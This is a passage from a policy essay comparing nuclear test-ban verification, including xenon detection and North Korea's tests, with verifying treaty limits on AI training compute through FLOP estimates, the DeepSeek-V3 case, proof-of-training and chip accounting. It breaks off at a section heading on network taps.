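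In the earlier cloud example, the classifier wrongly flagged about 10,000 permitted jobs. With six times as many jobs, it would wrongly flag about 60,000, while the number of violations might still be ten. This is pessimistic because developers use some of the extra chips to make jobs larger instead of more numerous. A monitor can also plan for reasonably regular growth. But the classifier's error rate would have to fall by more than half every year to keep the number of false alarms constant.

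Legal runs above a fixed limit become more common too. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model known to pass 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The current number above 10^26 is hard to establish because Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. The largest run it knows of trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

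Runs near the European limit are now routine for the biggest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### The same ability from less computing

Algorithmic progress means that better methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer may change the model's structure, choose better training examples, or find a better balance between the model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

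*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate draws on more than 200 test results for models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

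If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate the MIRI researchers use, they will be 27 times as efficient after three years. A developer could then match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP with a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. On a 29-day schedule, that run would need 3,700 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, and about 5 MW of power instead of 140 MW. That power draw is below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for satellite detection. A run just within a limit of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods.

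The gain over three years ranges from about sixfold at the slow end of the interval to about 150-fold at the fast end. Estimates of the rate differ partly because there is no single measure of ability. Scores on text prediction are easy to compare across a decade of models, but they leave out much of what developers gain from later training on instructions and problems.

Some algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain it could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If that is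 right, a low limit such as 10^24 FLOP might stay effective longer than one at 10^26. However, the finding depends on extrapolating from small experiments, and the next important innovation may help runs of every size.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A treaty organisation might anticipate a steady threefold annual gain, but it could have little warning of a sudden jump.

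A test ban's yield limit goes out of date much more slowly than a compute limit. A kiloton does the same damage to a city today as it did in the 1970s. Yield is an imperfect guide to military usefulness, since halving a missile's miss distance lets a warhead with about an eighth of the yield do the same damage to a hardened target. But better accuracy comes from the missile, takes years of flight testing, and helps only against some targets. For models trained in the same year with similar methods, total FLOP is a reasonably good guide to what governments worry about, but it is a poor way to compare a model from 2026 with one from 2029.

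### Computing after the training run

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute for each answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts from which a program selects the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one correct solution 88% of the time. The gain is smaller when the attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and may disappear if nobody can check the answers.

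A training limit doesn't count the computing a model uses to generate answers. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The developer could provide five billion such answers before the total reached 10^26 FLOP. The hundredfold saving in training that *Beyond Training* suggested would surely vary by task.

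Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a long context already in memory, so it depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip is equivalent to eight H200s.

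The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next Nvidia platform should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times. Even so, a monitor who converted chips into H100-equivalents would underestimate how much the newest chips add to a model's abilities after training.

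The MIRI researchers accept that their draft is weak here. They describe reasoning models as an early sign that training compute may matter less. They propose stopping training early, because once a developer has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

### Lowering the limit

If algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain each year, a compute limit would have to fall by two thirds annually to keep the ability of models trained within it constant. The prohibition threshold in MIRI's draft would fall from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, close to the level below which the draft now requires no monitoring. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. MIRI's researchers warn that consumer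 computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

If regulators lowered a compute limit, models that developers trained under the older limit would remain in use. Regulators also face pressure to raise their limits. As more models pass 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission has an administrative reason to raise its threshold and concentrate on the largest developers, while algorithmic progress gives it a safety reason to lower it.

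The MIRI draft tries to slow algorithmic progress by prohibiting research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The draft describes this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers would help to verify the ban. Inspectors would also check that approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only familiar methods, since a new method would suggest forbidden research. If the ban held, a fixed FLOP limit would remain effective for much longer. But a small group could devise a better algorithm without a large, detectable facility and test it in runs too small for anyone to monitor.

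### Limiting the chips

Growth in the world's stock of chips is a smaller problem if monitors know where the chips are. The MIRI researchers argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which is a fair objection to reading too much into percentages like those in the table. A state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents needs 29 days for the reference run, however many chips everyone else has. Their draft would therefore require existing chips to be located and new ones to be tracked. The largest cluster it would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025.

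Growth still matters if the monitors lose track of a constant share of the world's chips. One per cent of the stock in mid-2026 is 310,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the reference run in about nine days. One per cent of a stock of 190 million could finish it in a day and a half. Chips do go missing from official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. With its middle estimate of 660,000, the run would take just over four days.

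### Larger frontier runs

Defenders of remote monitoring can also point out that the runs most worth finding are growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's stock of computing capacity. Grok 4's training used about 0.3% of the computation that the chips sold by mid-2025 could do in a year. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the stock grew 2.6-fold, that share would be about 1.2% two years later.

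This gap in growth rates can't last forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than the supply of chips. A successful treaty would end the growth of legal frontier runs sooner, by holding them at the limit, while permitted inference kept growing. A violator could then gain an advantage with a run only somewhat larger than everyone else's, and the size of that run would not grow with the background of legal computing.

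A regulator can allow for growth by setting the limit relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. An agency that reviews safety reports could manage that number. A treaty meant to hold back the most capable models could not use such a rule, because the limit would rise with every new record.

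## Radioactive xenon and DeepSeek-V3: the evidence left afterwards

A government that missed a training run while it was under way might still hope to prove afterwards that it happened. Test-ban monitors sometimes get a second chance because radioactive xenon gas can leak out of the ground after an underground nuclear explosion. Seismic records can show that there was an explosion, but according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), governments, which make the final judgement under the treaty, can classify it as nuclear only once radioactivity is detected in the air.

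### How xenon dates an explosion

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, some of the fragments become radioactive xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to contain. Some may escape through cracks soon after an underground explosion, and more can seep out for weeks or months. The National Research Council attributes the seepage to changes in air pressure, which pump gas through fractures in the rock.

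Monitors look for four isotopes, or forms, of xenon, which decay at different speeds. The half-lives in the table come from *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018).

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.0003% | none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 11% | almost none |
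| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 40% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 67% | 4% |

After eight weeks, only the last two are worth looking for. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so the ratio between them works as a clock. If neither isotope is still forming, the ratio halves about every 9.4 days:

ratio after t days = starting ratio × 2^(−t/9.4)

Physicists can calculate the starting ratio of xenon isotopes for a nuclear explosion, so a measured ratio gives an approximate date of the explosion. The full calculation must also include some xenon-131m that keeps forming for weeks as radioactive iodine decays.

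Ratios of xenon isotopes also help to distinguish explosions from power reactors. An explosion creates its fission products instantly, and at first the short-lived isotopes are far more radioactive than the long-lived ones. In a power reactor, where fuel stays for more than a year, each isotope builds up until it decays as fast as it forms. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption* reports that the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 may be 10,000 times higher after an underground explosion than in a reactor release.

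Xenon from factories that make medical isotopes is harder to tell apart from xenon from a nuclear test. The factories typically irradiate uranium for only five to seven days and then dissolve it, which releases the xenon while it is still fresh. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) cites evidence that the xenon isotope ratios can be indistinguishable from those of an explosion. But in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) use measurements from the factories and find that the ratios do differ whenever xenon-131m is present.

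These factories are the largest source of the world's xenon background. One of the biggest, at Chalk River in Canada, stopped production in October 2016, but Hoffman and Berg found that typical xenon levels worldwide barely changed, partly because other producers made up the supply. The research reactor at Chalk River kept running, and many of its emissions also looked like those from a nuclear explosion. Hoffman and Berg conclude that screening by ratios alone would cause many false alarms. The CTBTO has asked producers for help, and in *Breakthrough in mitigating radioxenon emissions* (2013) it announced that four more had promised to cut their emissions and share emissions data.

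### North Korea's record

| Test | Xenon reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Xenon-133 in Canada after 12 to 16 days, and xenon in South Korea |
| May 2009 | None |
| February 2013 | Xenon-133 and xenon-131m in Japan after 55 days, with lower levels in Russia |
| January 2016 | Xenon-133 alone in Japan after six weeks |
| September 2016 | None that monitors have publicly tied to the test |
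| September 2017 | None at IMS stations; xenon-133 according to South Korea |

When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, only ten of the forty planned xenon stations existed, and none was nearby. According to an article by CTBTO scientists, weather models predicted when gas from the test would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada. The station there recorded raised xenon levels on 21 and 25 October, close to the predicted time, and the scientists ruled out the other known sources. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) calls xenon the only independent confirmation that the explosion was nuclear.

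The 2013 detection is the best example of using xenon to date a nuclear test. Japanese analysts found nothing significant for three weeks, according to JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. On 8 and 9 April, the station at Takasaki detected both isotopes above their normal range. The CTBTO (2013) reported that their ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, and that winds could have carried the gas from the test site, about 1,000 km away. A reactor could also have produced that ratio, so the CTBTO was still checking for other sources when it announced the detection. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, later concluded that the gas probably came from the test, but they could not tell whether the device had used uranium or plutonium.

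The evidence from January 2016 is weaker. Takasaki detected only xenon-133, so analysts had no isotope ratio from which to date the release. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues found in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (2017) that a delayed leak from the test site could explain the readings, and that no single civil source in normal operation could. They also calculated that any xenon-131m would have been too faint to detect. But the same station had recorded six high readings in 2015, when North Korea held no test. Kalinowski's summary of the network's work, *IMS Radioxenon Monitoring after the Announced Nuclear Tests of the DPRK* (2017), lists only the 2006 and 2013 tests as followed by xenon consistent with their time and place, and leaves the final judgement on the 2016 data to governments.

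The Japan Times (2017) reported that South Korea's nuclear regulator had found xenon-133 after North Korea's 2017 nuclear test, nine times with a detector on land and four times at sea, but the CTBTO found no radioactivity from the test. The Russian station best placed to detect an early leak was not working normally at the time.

Xenon can also raise a suspicion that nobody can confirm. In May 2010, stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected traces of it in air that had passed over North Korea. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, argued that the traces fitted a small, unannounced test, although no seismic station had reported one. Chinese seismologists later found a very small event from 12 May in old records. *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* describes a further analysis that concluded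 the event was probably natural.

The National Research Council estimates that xenon may be detectable off site after at least half of underground tests near 1 kt or larger. Failing to find xenon is therefore only weak evidence that no test took place. Suppose a monitor thinks a suspicious event is equally likely to have been a nuclear test or a chemical explosion, and that a test would leave detectable xenon half the time. Finding none lowers the probability of a test only from 50% to 33%.

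### The remains of a training run

A finished training run leaves plenty of evidence, but almost all of it consists of records.

| Evidence | What it could show | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameters, also called weights | The model's size and abilities | Anyone with access can copy them; the developer can withhold them |
| Checkpoints (parameters saved during the run) | How the model changed as it trained | The developer can delete or withhold them |
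| Logs | Chips used, hours and tokens processed | The developer or cloud provider can delete or alter them |
| Training data | How much text the model learned from | The developer can delete or withhold it |
| Invoices | Payments for chips and electricity | Suppliers keep their own copies, but can also withhold them |
| Staff who worked on the run | Its purpose, size and timing | They can talk or stay silent |

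Radioactive xenon escapes from a nuclear test whether or not the tester wants it to, and it decays at a fixed rate. The owner of a training log can keep it for decades or delete it immediately. A developer has less control over invoices and what staff know, because other people hold that information, but someone still has to give it to the monitor.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the 6ND rule

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model is a good case for testing what outsiders can learn, because the company published its weights and a detailed technical report. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to the report, it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

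The formula used earlier for INTELLECT-1, known as the 6ND rule, turns such figures into training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass has to work out how the error depends on each parameter and on the input to each layer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) explains that each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3:

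C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the reference run. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of published models, warns about this mistake.

The rule is an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which popularized it, leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, because this is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long passages at once. Reinforcement learning also needs 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2 if a second copy of the model evaluates the token.

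Chip time offers another way to estimate the total. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main part of training, on Nvidia H800s. This chip, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the reference run:

2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

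The two estimates differ by about 17%. They would agree exactly at 34% utilisation, which is ordinary for a large run. However, DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so its chips were further from their limit than 34% suggests.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because every input came from DeepSeek. Outsiders can check N by counting the parameters in the published weights, but they cannot count the training tokens or inspect the chips' logs. The cross-check catches careless or inconsistent reports, but a developer could understate a run and still pass the cross-check by reporting too few tokens and a matching number of chip-hours.

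### The argument over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek estimated that all of V3's training, including some later stages, cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's report says this leaves out earlier research and trial runs, but many news stories treated it as the cost of creating the model. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers.

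These figures are compatible, since they measure different things. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would take 54 days. If it had 50,000, it could in principle have done the same computation in just over two days, or a much larger one in 54. The size of the company's stock is therefore weak evidence of the size of this run. Outsiders established that $5.6 million was not the cost of building DeepSeek's whole operation, though the company had never claimed it was, but they did not independently verify the chip-hours.

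### What the weights and outputs reveal

Someone with only the weights could try to estimate the number of tokens from how well the model predicts text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. An analyst who knows a model's parameter count and measures its loss can use the formula to estimate how many tokens it was trained on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If the developer lowered that loss by 1% by using better training text, the analyst would infer about 1.6 times as many tokens as were actually used. Better algorithms cause the same error, and both training text and algorithms improve every year. The method can tell a tiny run from an enormous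 one, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model exceeds a legal limit.

*Hugging Carbon* takes a more practical approach, combining each model's structure with what its developer has published about the training. This works well for surveys of openly released models, but in a treaty dispute it would again rely on the suspect's own figures.

Distillation makes the weights still less informative. A developer distils a model by training it, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) counts the compute as

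C ≈ 6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

Training a 10-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for the student and another 8 × 10^23 to compute the teacher's outputs. Neither figure includes the teacher's own training. A monitor who examined only the student might attribute its abilities to a long training run, or miss that a much larger run had made them possible.

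Researchers can find some traces of distillation. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five well-known models had written a passage 97% of the time. A student model may inherit its teacher's writing habits. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that grammatical patterns identified a student's teacher more reliably than shared words and phrases did. Both studies chose among known candidates, so their methods would work poorly for a teacher that nobody outside the developer had seen.

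The accusations against DeepSeek show how hard it is to tell why one model's outputs resemble another's. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but did not publish it. DeepSeek later acknowledged, in material accompanying a *Nature* paper, that the web pages it had used for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately. Deliberate distillation and accidental inclusion could both produce similar outputs, and knowing which had occurred would not establish how many FLOP DeepSeek had used.

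### Proof from the developer

A developer that wants others to believe its account of a training run can hand over much more evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces proof-of-training-data, a procedure for convincing a verifier that particular data and code produced a particular set of weights. The developer supplies a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. It also commits to a digital fingerprint of the transcript, so that it cannot change the contents later without being detected.

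The verifier first checks that the starting parameters and the order of the data came from random numbers the developer could not choose freely. It then picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. Small differences are normal because chips vary in how they round numbers. The verifier also looks for short-lived memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has not seen, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data the developer says came just before it. If the whole transcript passes these checks, the verifier can calculate the run's total FLOP from the code and the data.

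Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier has to repeat a sample. If ten of a hundred stretches are false and the verifier repeats ten at random, it has a 67% chance of picking at least one false one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. The memorisation test is useful partly because it takes little enough computation to apply to the stretches that nobody repeats. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks then known against an earlier scheme, which had relied mainly on repeating parts of the run.

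The developer would have to give up the secrecy of its data, code and checkpoints. These are among its most valuable property, and a rival government is the last party it would want to show them to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides could jointly secure a small cluster and repeat parts of the training there. But the paper lists detecting data and code designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem, and warns that many of the technologies it describes do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

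Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the developer presents and cannot show that there were no others. A transcript for a distilled model could describe the student model's training accurately but omit the run that produced its teacher, so inspectors would also have to ask where any machine-written training text came from.

Cryptographers have tried to remove the need to reveal the data by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 67,000 times as many parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps.

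Proofs about a finished model's answers are closer to practical use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes software that proves which model produced a given reply. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. It can then attach a proof to each reply, which a customer can check in about 17 seconds for a 1,024-token request. Producing proofs still has a per-chip overhead of about 72 times compared with running the model normally.

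FlashProve could help a regulator confirm that the model a company offers to the public is the one that inspectors examined. It does not show how the company trained that model. The proof would work equally well for weights that took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

### A specific trace, and when it arrives

The sixth feature of a detectable explosion was a specific trace, and training runs have a partial equivalent. Matching parameters can link two copies of a model, as they can link the sites of a divided run, and they are better evidence of identity than any xenon ratio. But they identify the model, while a compute limit applies to the amount of computation used to train it. The evidence for that amount is in logs, data and chip records, which, unlike xenon, do not drift across borders.

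Timing is a separate problem. Xenon from the 2013 test took 55 days to reach Takasaki, but governments had the first seismic data in little more than an hour, so the gas only had to confirm what they strongly suspected. A monitor who discovers a training run from the finished model has had no earlier warning, and by then the developer may have been using the model for months.

A nuclear test is usually a step towards a weapon, so evidence that arrives two months late can still affect what happens next. A finished AI model, by contrast, is ready to use and easy to copy. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. DeepSeek published the figures that let outsiders calculate this together with the weights, which anyone could download. A treaty organisation could have used the figures to penalise DeepSeek or to watch its next run more closely, but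 it could not have recalled the copies.

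## Monitoring that the host state must admit: from the 1988 joint nuclear experiments to chip accounting

Logs, training data and saved parameters can show how large a training run was, but a foreign government normally sees them only if the developer or the host state hands them over. Test-ban monitoring has also depended on the host state's permission, more than people usually recognize. Seismic waves cross borders without permission, but governments have had to visit each other's test sites to learn how to interpret them, and some IMS stations are in the states they help to monitor.

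### Measuring each other's explosions

To help settle the dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the 150 kt limit, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one of each other's nuclear explosions on site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Both had a planned yield of 100 to 150 kt.

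The Americans lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the one that held the device. The shock wave progressively crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments at the surface measured how quickly the cable shortened. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the visitors can calculate the yield from this rate if they know the properties of the rock.

Seismologists can also use a yield measured this way to correct their seismic estimates. Suppose the visitors measure 120 kt at the site and distant stations record mb 6.0. The constant in the relation mb = constant + 0.75 log10(Y) is then 6.0 − 0.75 × 2.08, or 4.44. Once seismologists know the constant for a site, they can apply it to every other explosion there, including those that no visitor attended.

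A protocol signed in June 1990 set rules based on the experiment. Each state could measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kt, and could inspect the rock if the planned yield was above 35 kt. The testing state could fit equipment to stop the visitors' cables from picking up electrical signals that might reveal how the weapon worked. The Soviet Union carried out its last test seven weeks before the protocol took effect, so American teams never measured a Soviet test under it.

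Access made the yield estimates more accurate, but seismologists abroad could detect the explosions without it.

### The stations that went silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Two days later the IMS radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The Russian operators blamed communication problems. A deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally correct because the treaty was not in force. By 20 August, Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending their backlog of data.

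Russia could not take back evidence that had already left the country. Three seismic stations and one that records low-frequency sound had registered the explosion, and Norway's radiation authority found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border, though it could not tie them to the accident. The loss of data from the Russian stations mattered most for detecting radioactive particles and gas, which reach a detector only if the wind carries them there. An underground test in Russia would still register in Norway and Kazakhstan even if every Russian station stopped sending data.

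If the host state disconnects the meter in a data centre, no second set of stations abroad has a copy of the reading. The foreign government would still know that the readings had stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume it concealed a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would punish a state for closing a declared site to monitoring, but would have no effect on a site that nobody knew about.

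### Six layers of verification

Baker, who published a study of nuclear verification in 2023, wrote that later paper with four co-authors, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They divide the monitor's task into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, a monitor must confirm that the models and their outputs came from the work the operator describes, and that the models meet the agreed rules. For undeclared computing, it must confirm that known data centres have no unexplained chip time, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

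They propose six "layers", each of which they think could verify compliance without the others if states fully implemented it.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of each chip's activity | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
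| Analog sensors | Measure power use, for example, and compare it with the total expected from the declared work | Requires a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff report | Staff may lie successfully |
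| National intelligence | Collect information through informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Satellite images appear in the paper only as a supplement.

The layers are less independent for hidden sites than for declared ones. A power meter measures only the chips it is attached to, and a network tap copies only the traffic on its own cable, so neither can help find a site where nobody has installed them. Finding such a site depends mostly on informants, intelligence agencies and records of where chips went after they left the factory.

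Informants are the closest thing AI monitoring has to seismic waves, which cross borders without the host state's consent. An employee can contact a foreign government against the state's wishes, and intelligence agencies operate without its permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. But leaks are far less regular than seismic waves. Nobody can calculate the smallest training run that an informant would reveal with 90% probability, and a government can make leaks less likely by choosing its staff carefully or frightening them.

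*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and his co-authors are less sure. A United Nations brief (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can give credible evidence about their employers' claims. This protection is easiest to provide where the government wants the treaty to work, but an employee in a state that is breaking it would need help from abroad.

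### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can divide a run among sites. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity a treaty would limit, and few companies can make them. The United Nations brief reports that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a few factories could see most of the new supply.

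The simplest form of chip accounting needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. They could not safely ignore smaller sites, because several might be used together for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip cluster. Five such clusters of H100s could complete the reference run in about four months.

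Software could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server's request and the chip's reply take four milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 600 km away. A secret key stored in the chip shows which chip replied. Anyone who extracted the key could use it in another computer near the server, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering.

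Chip locations do not show what the chips have computed, so each operator would also keep a register of jobs, let the monitor check it, and show that too little chip time was left unaccounted for to allow a violation. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 100,000 chip-years available each year. The reference run takes 7,900 chip-years at 40% utilisation, so the operator must account for more than 92% of the site's time to rule it out. A cautious monitor would assume that a violator might use the chips at their peak rate, in which case the run would take about 3,200 chip-years and the operator would have to account for nearly 97%.

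This standard is demanding for one site, and it becomes much harder to meet as the number of chips grows. If an operator could split a run across unexplained hours at any site, the reference run would take only 0.053% of the yearly output of 15 million H100-equivalents. No register of commercial computing is likely to be that exact. Monitors would also have to guard the connections between sites, so that an operator could not assemble a large run from small amounts of unexplained computing at hundreds of them.

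### How soon the equipment could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, assessed whole agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing with the means then available, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere the report says they could do so "within a few years". It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can divide training among sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same technology, and that a treaty may have to cover their work.

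Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that requires special verification hardware in every relevant data centre. It also requires a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where the two sides can analyse sensitive records without exposing them. The report finds unilateral methods of limited use because one state cannot reliably learn what another is computing. Satellites and intelligence can still show the broad outline of the other state's investments in chips and power.

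Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they review need years of research. One exception might be a secure processor fitted beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it communicates with. They expected that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They argue that more access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors inside a building can directly check some things that would otherwise require proof from a remote device.

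Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Both forecasts come from people who favour the idea, and Astral Codex Ten's author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants for organisations building the equipment. The cost looks affordable even if it is several times higher than forecast. The time is harder to judge because states would have to convince themselves that the equipment can withstand attack by another state, which takes longer than making it work.

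### Checking a declared cluster with network taps

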